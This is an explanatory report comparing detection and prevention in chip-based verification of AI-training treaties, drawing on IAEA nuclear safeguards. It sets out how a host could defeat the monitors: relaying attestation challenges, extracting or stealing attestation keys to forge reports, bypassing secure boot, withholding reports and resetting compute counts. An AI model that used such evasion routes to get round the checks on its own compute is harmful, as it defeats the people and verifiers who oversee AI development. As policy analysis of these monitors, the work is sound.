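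One proposed design adds a small circuit that records the most recent change to the program memory. The firmware can't alter this record, and the attestation includes it, so a host that restored the approved firmware would still have to account for a recent change. One version relies on a secure clock, while the other needs no clock but must authenticate the verifier's requests. Researchers built both on a simple microcontroller and mathematically verified the circuits. The target devices have about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, so extending the result to a monitoring chip for AI hardware would take further work.

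A reset counter can also help a verifier detect altered firmware that ran between reports. If the chip measures firmware only at start-up, the host has to restart it once to install the altered version and again to restore the approved one. A TPM includes a reset counter in its signed quote. If the counter is 41 in one report and 43 in the next, the chip has started twice in between, and a verifier with a measurement from only one of those start-ups can ask about the other. Arch Linux's manual page *tpm2_readclock(1)* defines the counter as the number of resets since someone last cleared the TPM, so a treaty chip would have to prevent the host from clearing the TPM.

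Power cuts and routine maintenance also raise a reset counter. Baker and colleagues suggest a more selective counter, which goes up with every clock cycle that the chip runs without properly signed firmware. Restarting with properly signed firmware would leave it unchanged. On a chip running at a billion cycles a second, three hours of unsigned firmware would add about 10.8 trillion to the count, and a 64-bit counter would take more than 500 years to overflow. It would show how long unsigned firmware had run, but not what the firmware had done. The counter also needs a signature check like the one in secure boot, and hardware that the firmware can't switch off.

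Baker and colleagues also mention evidence from outside the start-up process. An electricity meter could help confirm that equipment had run continuously. Alternatively, the verifier could send a chip a secret password at start-up, which the chip would hold in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If the chip could return the password months later, it had probably stayed on throughout.

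### What a matching report can miss

An attacker who exploits a flaw in approved firmware after start-up can change what the chip does without changing its recorded measurements. Later reports then match the reference values even though the operation count is false. Some processors can start a fresh chain of measurements without a restart, using what TCG calls a dynamic root of trust. This would catch altered code, but not attacks that change only the data the code uses or the order in which its existing instructions run. Catching those requires monitoring the program as it runs, which is harder than hashing a file.

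TCG says roots of trust "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable" from the reports. Baker and colleagues expect attestation to catch less sophisticated tampering, but not necessarily firmware built to hide its own changes. They suggest taking a random sample of chips apart and scanning each layer with an electron microscope, ideally only where the first code is stored. This destroys the sampled chips. If 1% of the chips were rigged, a random sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one rigged chip. The host must not be able to choose which chips the inspectors take.

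A host could also relay the challenge to an unaltered chip elsewhere, which would answer on behalf of the altered chip attached to an AI processor. The report would be genuine, but it would come from the wrong chip. TCG addresses this with a certificate for the physical connection between the TPM and the machine it measures, but a host could make the certificate out of date by moving parts. Building the monitor into the AI chip, or sealing both in a tamper-responsive enclosure, would make substitution harder. For clusters that mix compliant and malicious chips, Baker and colleagues suggest that compliant chips check whether their neighbours are running the required software before working with them.

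The host could also withhold the reports, which a verifier abroad could mistake for a broken cable. A protected count of the reports each chip has generated would help, but only if the host reconnected the chip. If the chip had produced 90 reports and the verifier had received 83, the verifier would then know that seven were missing. Baker and colleagues propose this kind of count for the certificates in which chips record their workloads.

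### Extracted keys and recent findings

Someone who extracts a chip's attestation key can sign any measurements they like without the chip. The verifier's checks would all succeed, because the signature and nonce would be correct and the forged measurements would match the reference values. A stolen key compromises one chip if each chip has its own key, but the whole product line if they all share one. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone could also copy keys during manufacture or get a key of their own certified as genuine.

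Extracting secrets from security hardware used to look harder than it does now. In 2010 the security researcher Christopher Tarnovsky said he had obtained secrets from an Infineon TPM after six months of work on that one type of chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack on server processors that used physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines and showed that the stolen keys could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. AMD said it did not plan to issue a fix because its security design doesn't cover physical attacks, and Intel also called such attacks out of scope.

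A company renting cloud servers can usually rely on the provider to guard the building against physical attacks, which the manufacturers exclude from the threats they defend against. Under a treaty, the host state guards the building, so the verifier would worry most about physical attacks.

Google researchers also showed in 2025 that someone with administrator access could make certain AMD processors accept microcode that AMD hadn't approved. Microcode is the layer of instructions beneath the firmware that controls how a processor works. AMD released an update that didn't require new hardware, and customers could use attestation reports to check whether a server had the update. But someone with a stolen attestation key could still claim that an unrepaired server was up to date. Verifiers would need a way to revoke individual keys, and probably to inspect and replace the chips they belonged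 to.

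## Why do arms control treaties mostly detect violations instead of preventing them?

Measured boot works like most arms control. Inspectors, cameras and seals show the other parties what a state has done, but few treaties let outsiders stop the state from doing it. The best-documented case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States that join it without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and they accept checks, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

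### From a treaty text to an inspection calendar

The template for these checks is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 gives the objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful use to weapons or unknown purposes, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. The paragraph doesn't require the agency to stop a diversion, and other paragraphs limit its power to do so. For example, when a state sends nuclear material abroad, inspectors may measure it and seal the container, but they may not delay the shipment.

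An IAEA commentary explains that, because of the phrase about unknown purposes, inspectors don't have to find out what a state did with diverted material or show that it went into a bomb. An AI treaty could similarly let the verifier act on unapproved firmware without first proving that a forbidden training run took place.

The agency had to decide how much material matters and how soon it must notice a loss in order to turn paragraph 28 into a schedule. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for waste. The time limit depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives the quantities and conversion times below, and the 2001 edition gives the detection goals.

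| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium oxide | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals roughly follow the conversion times, except in the first row. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have finished components about three weeks before the next one, though it would still have to assemble the weapon. The agency could also relax the one-month, three-month and one-year goals for a state where it had found no sign of undeclared material. It now draws up a separate plan for each state that takes account of the state's nuclear industry and record of cooperation.

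Inspectors usually check a random sample. The 2001 glossary lists two standard chances of detecting a diversion, 90% and 20%. Suppose a store holds 300 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so that a state must empty four of them to get 8 kg. If inspectors check 131 containers, they miss the diversion only if all four empty ones are among the other 169:

P(miss) = (169/300) × (168/299) × (167/298) × (166/297) ≈ 9.9%

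That meets the 90% standard. For the 20% standard, 17 containers would be enough. Both results assume that an inspector who checks an empty container always notices that it is empty.

INFCIRC/153 also limits the amount of inspection. A reactor or a sealed store gets at most one-sixth of one inspector's working year, though larger plutonium plants can get much more. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice at sites with plutonium or highly enriched uranium and a week's notice elsewhere, and may make some visits unannounced. The agency carried out 2,262 inspections in the year to June 2022, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace. Even so, Roberts argues in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the agency lacks the resources to meet its time goals at every facility, and finds "scant evidence" that it has ever prevented a diversion in time.

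### What a seal does when someone opens it

The agency's equipment takes the same approach. One of its seals, the electronic optical sealing system, consists of a loop of optical fibre and a small electronic unit. An inspector might thread the loop through the lid of a cask of spent fuel. The unit sends a pulse of light around the loop at short intervals, and if the light returns, the loop is closed.

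If the plant's operator opens the seal's loop to move the fuel, the lid comes off normally. The seal records the date, time and length of the opening in encrypted memory. Inspectors can read this record remotely or on a visit and compare it with what the operator declared. The agency lets operators attach and detach these seals themselves (Fournier, 2016, *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*). Like the event log in measured boot, the seal's memory records a change without blocking it.

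Most of the agency's seals are simpler. The newest type, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, has no battery or electronics. An inspector takes three photographs when attaching it and compares them with new ones on the next visit, according to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*. With the older copper and brass seal, the inspector had to cut the wire and take the seal back to Vienna to confirm it was genuine, which delayed the result. Sandia National Laboratories (2024), a US nuclear weapons laboratory that also develops seals, compares these devices to the foil on medicine bottles, which shows that someone has opened the bottle but doesn't keep them out.

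The agency protects its own evidence most strongly. Its surveillance cameras sit in tamper-indicating housings, and a further protected core inside each camera holds the cryptographic keys. The agency can therefore trust the camera's pictures, but the camera cannot control the crane it films.

The closest nuclear counterpart to a chip that counts operations is a monitor for research reactors, which Fournier also describes. A reactor running above its declared power could be making plutonium. The monitor measures the temperature and flow of the cooling water to calculate the reactor's power. If the power is too high, an inspector can investigate, but the monitor doesn't shut the reactor down.

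The 2001 glossary lists a broken seal as a possible anomaly, meaning something that might result from diversion or that prevents inspectors from ruling diversion out. The agency then has to find the cause, because a broken seal isn't automatically a violation.

### Why states accept seals more readily than locks

Sovereignty is the most obvious reason. A lock that prevented violations would let an outsider make decisions that normally belong to the host government. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can object to particular inspectors, and inspectors may not operate a facility or direct its staff, so they have to ask for a valve to be opened. The same states accepted serious limits on their sovereignty when they gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and let foreign officials measure their plutonium, but they kept control of the plants they were entitled to run. A government that reasoned this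 way might accept secure boot on a monitoring chip, because it restricts only the monitor's firmware, but refuse a chip that could halt its computers.

Safety is a stronger reason to choose detection over prevention at reactors than at data centres. If an outsider locked a cooling valve, the operators might be unable to open it in an emergency, and INFCIRC/153 requires inspectors to avoid affecting a plant's safety. Halting a training run wastes money and time but is unlikely to hurt anyone. However, War on the Rocks notes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Stopping all of these because of one damaged firmware file could be dangerous, so in data centres the safety argument applies mainly to chip designs that shut down everything.

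Fear of espionage has limited inspections. In the early 1960s, seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Inspectors could settle the question by visiting the site, but a visit also gave them a chance to spy. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

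This history explains why states restrict detection, but not why they would prefer it to prevention. A lock, unlike a camera, doesn't need to send information to outsiders. In principle, a chip that only refused unapproved firmware would reveal less about the host than one that reported every start-up. The need for secrecy is therefore a reason to prefer secure boot, provided the verifier will trust a chip that reports nothing about its firmware.

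States find it harder to agree on locks than on monitoring, because they must decide who holds the key. During a crisis, a rival with that key could shut down power stations or, under an AI treaty, data centres. The IAEA describes itself as an "objective international auditor", and an auditor has less power to abuse. If a state disputes what a camera's pictures mean, the plant can keep running during the dispute. A lock would also be on the host's territory, where the host could cut it open. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras in 2002, and locks would probably have delayed it only briefly.

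The choice of key holder is just as hard for AI chips, where any state whose signature is required can block an urgent repair.

Finally, governments may not need to block violations if the fear of being caught is enough to deter them. According to the 2022 glossary, deterrence should rise with the agency's ability to detect violations, but its level is "essentially non-quantifiable". The historical record is encouraging but limited. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on US and Soviet arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system in each category had no known major failure, and these systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations.

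Weaker systems did worse. The IAEA's earlier safeguards focused on facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system. The small number of known attempts under the stronger systems could mean that detection deterred violators, or that few of the states involved wanted to cheat. That number also leaves out any violations that nobody has discovered.

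### Iklé's objection

The American strategist Fred Iklé (1961) argued in *After Detection* that detection deters a violator only if a response follows. A government that expects its rivals to protest but do nothing more has little reason to fear being caught.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance of detection, q the chance that the other parties respond once they know, L the loss their response would cause, and G the gain from the violation, which the violator keeps even if caught. Cheating doesn't pay if:

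p × q × L > G

Suppose a violator would lose five times what it gained if the other parties responded. With a 90% chance of detection, the chance that they respond to a detected violation must be above 22% to deter it. Perfect detection would lower that requirement only to 20%. If the violator thinks the chance of a response is just 10%, even perfect detection won't deter it. Past a certain point, money spent on better seals or attestation adds little deterrence unless the other parties also become more likely to act.

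Defenders of safeguards can reply that detection also helps states that do not intend to cheat, because inspections let them prove their compliance. This can reduce their neighbours' distrust and so remove one motive for acquiring weapons. The IAEA says deterrence matters in very few real cases, if any. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) reported that many member states were emphasising assurance of compliance more than deterrence. But such assurance is most useful between states already inclined to comply, and it does little about a determined violator, which was Iklé's concern.

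The parties could instead make a response more likely by agreeing on it in advance. INFCIRC/153 partly does this. If the IAEA's governing board finds that the agency can't verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, the board may report the state to the United Nations Security Council, after giving the state a reasonable chance to reassure it. The board doesn't have to prove a diversion, so a state can't avoid being reported simply by obstructing the inspectors. But the board isn't obliged to report the state. The United States and China could also each veto a Security Council resolution, so an AI agreement between them would need some other response.

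Under a limit on AI training, a state that learned of another party's violation could respond by resuming its own large training runs, strengthening its defences or withdrawing from the agreement. It wouldn't need the Security Council's approval, and the violator would have reason to expect a response because these steps serve the responding state's own interests. But that state has to learn of the violation while it still has time to catch up.

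Iklé's question also applies to prevention. If the host bypasses secure boot, the other parties still have to decide how to respond, and they may learn of the bypass later than they would have with measured boot.

### When treaties did prevent violations

Some agreements have removed a state's ability to break them, at least for a time. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with inspectors from the other side present. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. It also removed the core vessel of its unfinished reactor at Arak and filled the vessel with concrete so that nobody could use it to produce plutonium.

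In each case, the host had agreed to a physical step in advance and carried it out itself. Inspectors could confirm the result, and nobody had to hold a key afterwards. Undoing the step would have taken much longer than breaking a seal, because the host would have had to build new missiles, enrich more uranium or make a new reactor vessel.

Some of these steps lasted longer than others. Iran kept many of its centrifuges, and in 2019, after the United States had left the agreement, its uranium stockpile passed the agreed limit again. Inspectors still had to watch for new production. Seals remained useful even where states had dismantled weapons. Sandia National Laboratories describes them as a way to show that nobody has diverted nuclear material from storage.

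Under INFCIRC/153, safeguards on a batch of nuclear material end once the IAEA determines that it has been used up, is too diluted for any relevant nuclear use, or is practically impossible to recover. They also end when the material goes abroad and the receiving state takes responsibility for it. Until then, the IAEA keeps checking the material, however securely the state stores it.

A chip that refuses unapproved firmware doesn't pass this test, because the host keeps a working chip and the AI processor beside it. The parties would agree on secure boot in advance, and the fuses that hold its keys are physical and irreversible, but the protection has to succeed at every start-up, and a stolen signing key could defeat it. Unlike destroying a missile, secure boot leaves the restricted equipment intact, so the verifier would have to keep checking that the protection still worked.

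Chips do offer closer equivalents to these measures. A state could destroy surplus AI processors or ship them abroad. A manufacturer could permanently cut the high-speed links that let thousands of processors work on one model, much like pouring concrete into the reactor vessel. Each of these steps would also end some lawful uses, which makes it harder to accept than a rule about firmware.

### Minutes to change, months to train

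The comparison with nuclear treaties has limits, and timing is one of the most important. Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of using chips to verify limits on AI training would be no worse than those nuclear arms control managed. The preparations include secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete verification system that states could quickly extend. Baker also stresses that states would need to catch violators quickly. The nuclear detection goals are based on estimates of how long it takes to turn uranium or plutonium into metal components, but nobody has an equally settled figure for AI.

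Part of the reason is that the forbidden computing takes much longer than the tampering that allows it. A technician can replace a chip's firmware in minutes, and a host that has prepared the new version beforehand could update a whole cluster within hours. If the host of the example cluster switched to altered firmware on reaching the limit of 10²⁶ operations, it would need about another 72 days to reach 1.5 × 10²⁶. A verifier that checked once a month would learn of the change at least six weeks before then, provided the check worked.

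The margin depends on how much extra computing would do harm. If 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations were enough, the host would need only about two weeks, and a monthly check could come too late. With ten times as many chips, it would need a day and a half. A host that already had a dangerous model might be able to use it straight away, without further training.

Engineers can measure how fast a cluster works, but they can't tell governments how much extra computing is dangerous. War on the Rocks points out that the Soviet and US figures of three and seven inspections were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical results. A detection goal for AI would probably be a political judgment too.

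They also disagree about how much a lead in AI matters. If a rival can catch up after a few months, a warning within weeks is valuable, and the detection model works reasonably well for AI too. But if the first state to cross some threshold gains a lasting advantage, a warning after that point is useless. The case for accepting the drawbacks of prevention is then much stronger, provided the likely leader would sign at all.

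## Which approach do proposals for AI agreements rely on, and can a chip combine the two?

Most proposals for AI agreements rely on detecting violations, as arms control does. The most detailed ones still use secure boot to make detection work, and many add a way to stop or slow the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, "typically by detecting violations". *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and four include verification mechanisms inside AI chips. Six include either a kill switch or an offline licence, a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops or slows. That last count should probably be seven, because Baker and colleagues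 describe two versions of offline licences and the comparison doesn't credit them with either.

A proposal can include any of these without specifying what a monitoring chip should do with unapproved firmware. Two groups examine that question in more detail but draw the line between prevention and detection differently.

### Secure boot as a tool for detection

Baker and colleagues make secure boot a prerequisite for all monitoring inside the AI chip, but they require it only to be tamper-evident, not to withstand tampering by the host. Unless the chip can also resist tampering outright, inspectors would have to examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering.

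The design uses prevention to protect the firmware and detection to verify the treaty. If the host learned to skip the signature check by drilling into each chip's package, it could run unapproved firmware for weeks. The design would still meet the standard if inspectors found the holes, because the verifier would stop trusting those chips and ask what the host had been doing with them.

Even a treaty that only needs detection has a use for blocking unapproved firmware in the RAND design, because the verifier needs every workload certificate. Each chip signs these certificates, which state that a particular model came from particular code and data. A chip with unapproved firmware could train a model and sign nothing. If only approved firmware can start, every workload produces a certificate, and the verifier can use the chip's protected count to detect any that the host withholds.

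Baker and colleagues also use the term "secure boot" more broadly than usual, explaining in a footnote that it includes remote firmware attestation. An official who read that an agreement requires secure boot might conclude that the chips must block unapproved firmware. Measured boot could instead provide much of what the proposal needs, if unapproved firmware couldn't use the signing key and the chip counted the time it spent running such firmware. The main advantage of blocking here is that the chip never runs unapproved firmware, so there is no such time to explain.

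Two details affect whether the host could accept or evade the arrangement. The parties could stop the manufacturer from approving firmware by revoking its key. The proposal counts switching secure boot off as tampering. A firmware update could remove the option to switch it off, but manufacturers that tried this left flaws that attackers exploited.

### Records of the past and promises about the future

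*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes FlexHEG, a design that puts an AI chip and a monitoring processor in a protective enclosure. They argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify how a host has used its chips. For promises about how the host will use them, they argue that the enclosure must be tamper-responsive and permanently disable the AI chip before an attacker can get around the rules or extract the keys.

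The difference comes from what the violator wants. A host that cheats in secret, called a covert adversary, needs the verifier to keep believing its reports. If inspectors find a damaged enclosure, they stop trusting the chip's reports and the deception fails. An overt adversary has decided to break the agreement openly and no longer needs anyone to believe its reports, so a broken seal does it no harm.

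Suppose the host declares on 31 December that none of its training runs passed 10²⁶ operations that year. Intact seals and matching attestations support the claim, and nothing the host does afterwards can make it false. But seals and attestations can't enforce a promise about the coming year, because the host could keep every seal intact until June, then cut them all open in front of the inspectors and train whatever it likes. Only hardware that stops working when someone opens it would prevent this.

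Tamper evidence has a weakness even for verifying the past, because tampering goes unnoticed until someone inspects the enclosure. A host that opens the enclosure and copies the signing key inside can forge reports at once, and the verifier will accept them until an inspector sees the damage. With yearly inspections, the 72-day forbidden part of the example run could easily be over by then.

Petrie and Aarne describe a middle course that would narrow this gap. The enclosure could contain a physically unclonable function, a structure whose small manufacturing differences produce a secret key when the device measures them. This structure could be a conductive mesh inside the enclosure's wall, and it wouldn't need a battery. Cutting the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can't reconstruct its key or sign another attestation. But producing the key may take seconds, which is too slow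 to stop some attacks. The AI chip would also keep working unless it needed the same key to decrypt something essential, such as its firmware. A state could get around that by obtaining one decrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer.

Full tamper response needs battery-powered sensors that stay on when the power is off, and a way to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to destroy it. Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through critical parts. Thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny links that start open and close permanently under high voltage, could be spread through the chip, and closing them would ruin it. A more experimental idea is to put nanothermite on the chip's surface and ignite it. Designers could add capacitors to existing chips, but antifuses have to be part of the original design.

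Such an enclosure must also let out heat, up to 1,200 watts from a single Nvidia B200 chip. Ideally, nobody would open it for repairs, but avoiding repairs would be hard in a large cluster. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. A sealed unit might therefore have to contain spare chips. Petrie and Aarne found four products on sale with the highest US rating for resisting physical attack. Nobody has publicly broken these products, but Petrie and Aarne think states probably could.

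Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, following the IAEA's model, rather than to prevent it absolutely. That standard suits attestation and the counting of operations, but not the survey's off-switches, which have to work even when the host no longer cares what inspectors find.

The same distinction applies to firmware updates. If the chips only provide evidence, the host can install updates when it likes, because each attestation identifies the firmware version that produced it. But when an update adds a rule that the chips must enforce, a host that dislikes the rule can keep the old version. Petrie and Aarne would therefore tie updates to an offline licence that states a minimum version number. A chip with older firmware would stop when its current licence ran out.

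An update could also make a chip that only monitors use start restricting it. Petrie and colleagues would let anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states set the rules. A host that agreed to be monitored would want to know who could later change the firmware to restrict its use of the chip. One safeguard is for the chip to always allow some slower use, whatever later updates require. However, this minimum is hard to choose, and if the permanent part that guarantees it had a security flaw, the flaw would remain unless the host cooperated in repairing it.

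### Compliance locks and offline licences

A compliance lock makes an AI chip refuse prohibited work. Baker and colleagues want it mainly to guard against secret data centres, which a verifier can't detect from the reports of known chips. If every chip left the factory with a lock, a host that hid 5,000 of them in a tunnel still couldn't use them for a forbidden run. A lock can't stop the use of chips made without one, so the verifier would first have to find the factories and the older clusters, which is a large task. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research institute Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them.

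A lock on large training runs requires a count of the computing that has gone into a model, and no single chip does more than a small part of it. Petrie and Aarne propose that each monitor keep a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work contributed to the data it holds. When a chip sends data, its monitor sends the log too, and the receiving monitor keeps the higher figure for each entry. The separate entries prevent double counting. If chip A does 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total on A could reach 5,000. The log gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, much less than the data that AI chips normally exchange.

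The host could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model, taking it out of the cluster and loading it again as if it were new data. The monitors could respond by requiring proof that outside data is at least three months old. In the example, a host that stopped at 10²⁶ operations and restarted from the saved model would then reach 1.5 × 10²⁶ after about 308 days instead of 217. The delay gives the verifier time but doesn't prevent a modest violation like this one. The rule works better against very large violations. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10²⁷ operations this way would take at least 30 months.

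An offline licence is a simpler kind of lock. The chip sends a request containing a nonce, and the licensing authority signs a reply with the same nonce and an allowance, measured in time or in operations. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory and adds the allowance to its balance, which it counts down as it works. A technician can carry the licence in on a storage device, so the data centre needs no outside connection.

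Designers differ on what should happen when the balance reaches zero. A RAND design that Ansari describes would cut the chip to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the example cluster would need about 40 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A design by James Petrie would instead scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic the chip needs and each requiring its own licence. One block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 1% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, which makes them harder to target than a single monitoring processor. They would also be harder to enclose, because they would lie exposed across the surface of the chip.

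A chip can measure how long a licence lasts with a clock or by counting its own working cycles. A clock can run down a licence while the chip is idle, but it needs continuous power and protection from tampering. Counting cycles requires no clock, but the host can save up licences by leaving chips idle and then use them all at once. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring reports of use to prevent this.

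Usually the verifier, or a group of states, would grant the licences, perhaps only if the workload certificates were in order. This would let outsiders stop the host's computers, and Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also describe a version that removes this power. A small set of the host's own chips would grant every licence, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips, for example by tapping the network or controlling access to the room.

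Suppose the host has declared 20,000 AI chips and secretly has 5,000 more. If the hidden chips request licences, the verifier sees requests from 25,000 chips and learns about the hidden cluster. If they don't, they slow down or stop. The verifier never has the power to refuse a licence. The host would still depend on the few licensing chips, which a rival might sabotage, so it would want backups in secure places whose existence the verifier could confirm. This version uses licensing to detect hidden chips, but it wouldn't hold back a host that had stopped caring about detection, since the host could go on licensing itself.

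### How close the hardware is to ready

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist, "near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without new fundamental research, "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means it is only a concept. Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, not on tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

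| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable |
| Attestation and licensing built on existing commercial chip security | Near-term |
| The same, secure against a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Attestation of workloads on AI chips, to the standard a regulator or treaty would need | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG monitoring processor and enclosure | Requires R&D |
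| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures to start | Speculative |

The ratings give little reason to choose detection over prevention for its readiness, since a chip that does either reliably needs years of work. Both depend on keeping a state from extracting keys or replacing firmware. Human inspectors are much closer to ready than either kind of chip and could start now. Remote disablement also has a political problem, because many states would refuse to give an outsider that much power over their computing.

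Estimates of the time needed vary with the design. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research, but that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Seventeen months later, Ansari still listed FlexHEG among mechanisms without a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne expect a basic tamper-evident enclosure to take one to three years. If the monitor has to be part of the AI chip, they estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work until chips with monitors replace those without. Most of the uncertainty is about how soon manufacturers would add the monitor to their designs.

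States could shorten the wait by paying to replace chips early. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price per chip, the example cluster would cost $600 million.

Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size of facility each policy would fail, as better algorithms let smaller clusters produce dangerous models. They expect control over known facilities to survive this trend, because an operator can always cut the power to a whole building. They expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first, since satellites may miss data centres below about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. On their account, on-chip monitoring mainly lets permitted work continue when the alternative is a complete shutdown. But somebody has to cut the power, and in a host state that person works for the host or with its permission,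 so this form of control is reliable only while the host cooperates.

### Four ways to combine blocking and recording

A chip can both block unapproved firmware and record it. The same root of trust can check a signature, store a measurement and apply a penalty, and the host's options depend on which of these functions designers combine.

| Response to unapproved firmware | What the host can still do | What the verifier learns |
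|---|---|---|
| Block it and record the attempt | Run any approved version the chip accepts, or leave the monitor off | Which approved version ran and, once the chip reports again, what it rejected |
| Run it without the reporting key | Run any firmware, and regain the key by restoring the approved version | That valid reports stopped; with a second key, also the hash of the new firmware |
| Run it and blow a fuse | Run any firmware, but never remove the mark | That it happened, even after the host restores the approved version |
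| Run it for a limited time | Run any firmware until the time is used up | The most computing that could have escaped monitoring |

Nvidia's H100, which is already on the market, uses the first combination. According to Ansari, it has keys fused into the chip at manufacture, a secure boot process that checks signed firmware, and attestation reports that a protected part of the server's main processor can verify. Nvidia built the chip for data centres whose owners want security, and Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that the company did not claim protection against sophisticated physical tampering.

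Adding measurements to secure boot protects against a stolen signing key. A host with the key can sign its own firmware, and secure boot will accept it. But the firmware's hash won't match any reference value, so the next accurate attestation will reveal it. Secure boot also helps when the chip's reporting system is damaged, because the chip still refuses firmware without a valid signature. However, both protections depend on the same code, which the chip runs first. A flaw in that code, or a fault attack that makes it skip both the signature check and the measurement, would defeat both protections.

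A chip can start any firmware but give the reporting key, which signs operation counts, only to the approved version. This suits a host that wants to repair its own machines. DICE, the design in which the key depends on the firmware's hash, does this without an extra rule. However, the verifier sees only that reports have stopped. To show why, a lower layer of the chip could use a second key to sign a short statement that gives the new firmware's hash and confirms that the layer withheld the reporting key.

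The penalty ends as soon as the host restores the approved version, so a host could switch repeatedly between approved and unapproved firmware. To leave a permanent record, the root of trust would blow a fuse before starting any firmware without an approved signature. The lower layer would then include the fuse's state in later attestations, because the unapproved firmware might omit it.

A single fuse looks the same after one mistaken installation as after a hundred deliberate ones. A row of 64 would let the chip record 64 separate starts, after which it would have to refuse any more. The host could also try to stop a fuse from blowing, because that takes a stronger electrical pulse than normal operation and the host controls the power supply. The root of trust should therefore read the fuse afterwards and refuse to start the firmware if the fuse is still intact. This check adds a small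 piece of secure boot to the design, because the host may run anything, but only after the chip has recorded the fact.

A grace period limits how much computing the host could do with unapproved firmware. Suppose each chip may run such firmware for 14 days and then stops. Even if the host used the full period on all 20,000 chips, it could do only about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the treaty limit. A 30-day period would allow about a fifth. Using the chips at different times wouldn't raise the total, as long as restoring the approved firmware didn't restart the period. To prevent a restart, the chip would need to keep a running total, with a limit such as 14 days in any year. Counting working cycles is better here than using a clock, because the purpose is to limit computing and idle chips do none.

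The closest commercial precedent for the grace period is Intel On Demand, which applies to licensing rather than firmware. Customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already have, and Ansari reports that RAND's researchers compared it to their offline licence. It shows that a company can sell chips whose functions depend on a signed permission. However, Intel's customers have a contract with the company and little reason to spend millions on defeating the lock, while a host state might have good reason to.

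A monitoring chip could combine these responses by immediately withholding the reporting key, recording each unapproved start in a fuse and shutting down after 14 days. But stopping the monitor affects training only if the AI chip can't work without it, so Petrie and Aarne would place the monitor on the only path for data and instructions into the AI chip.

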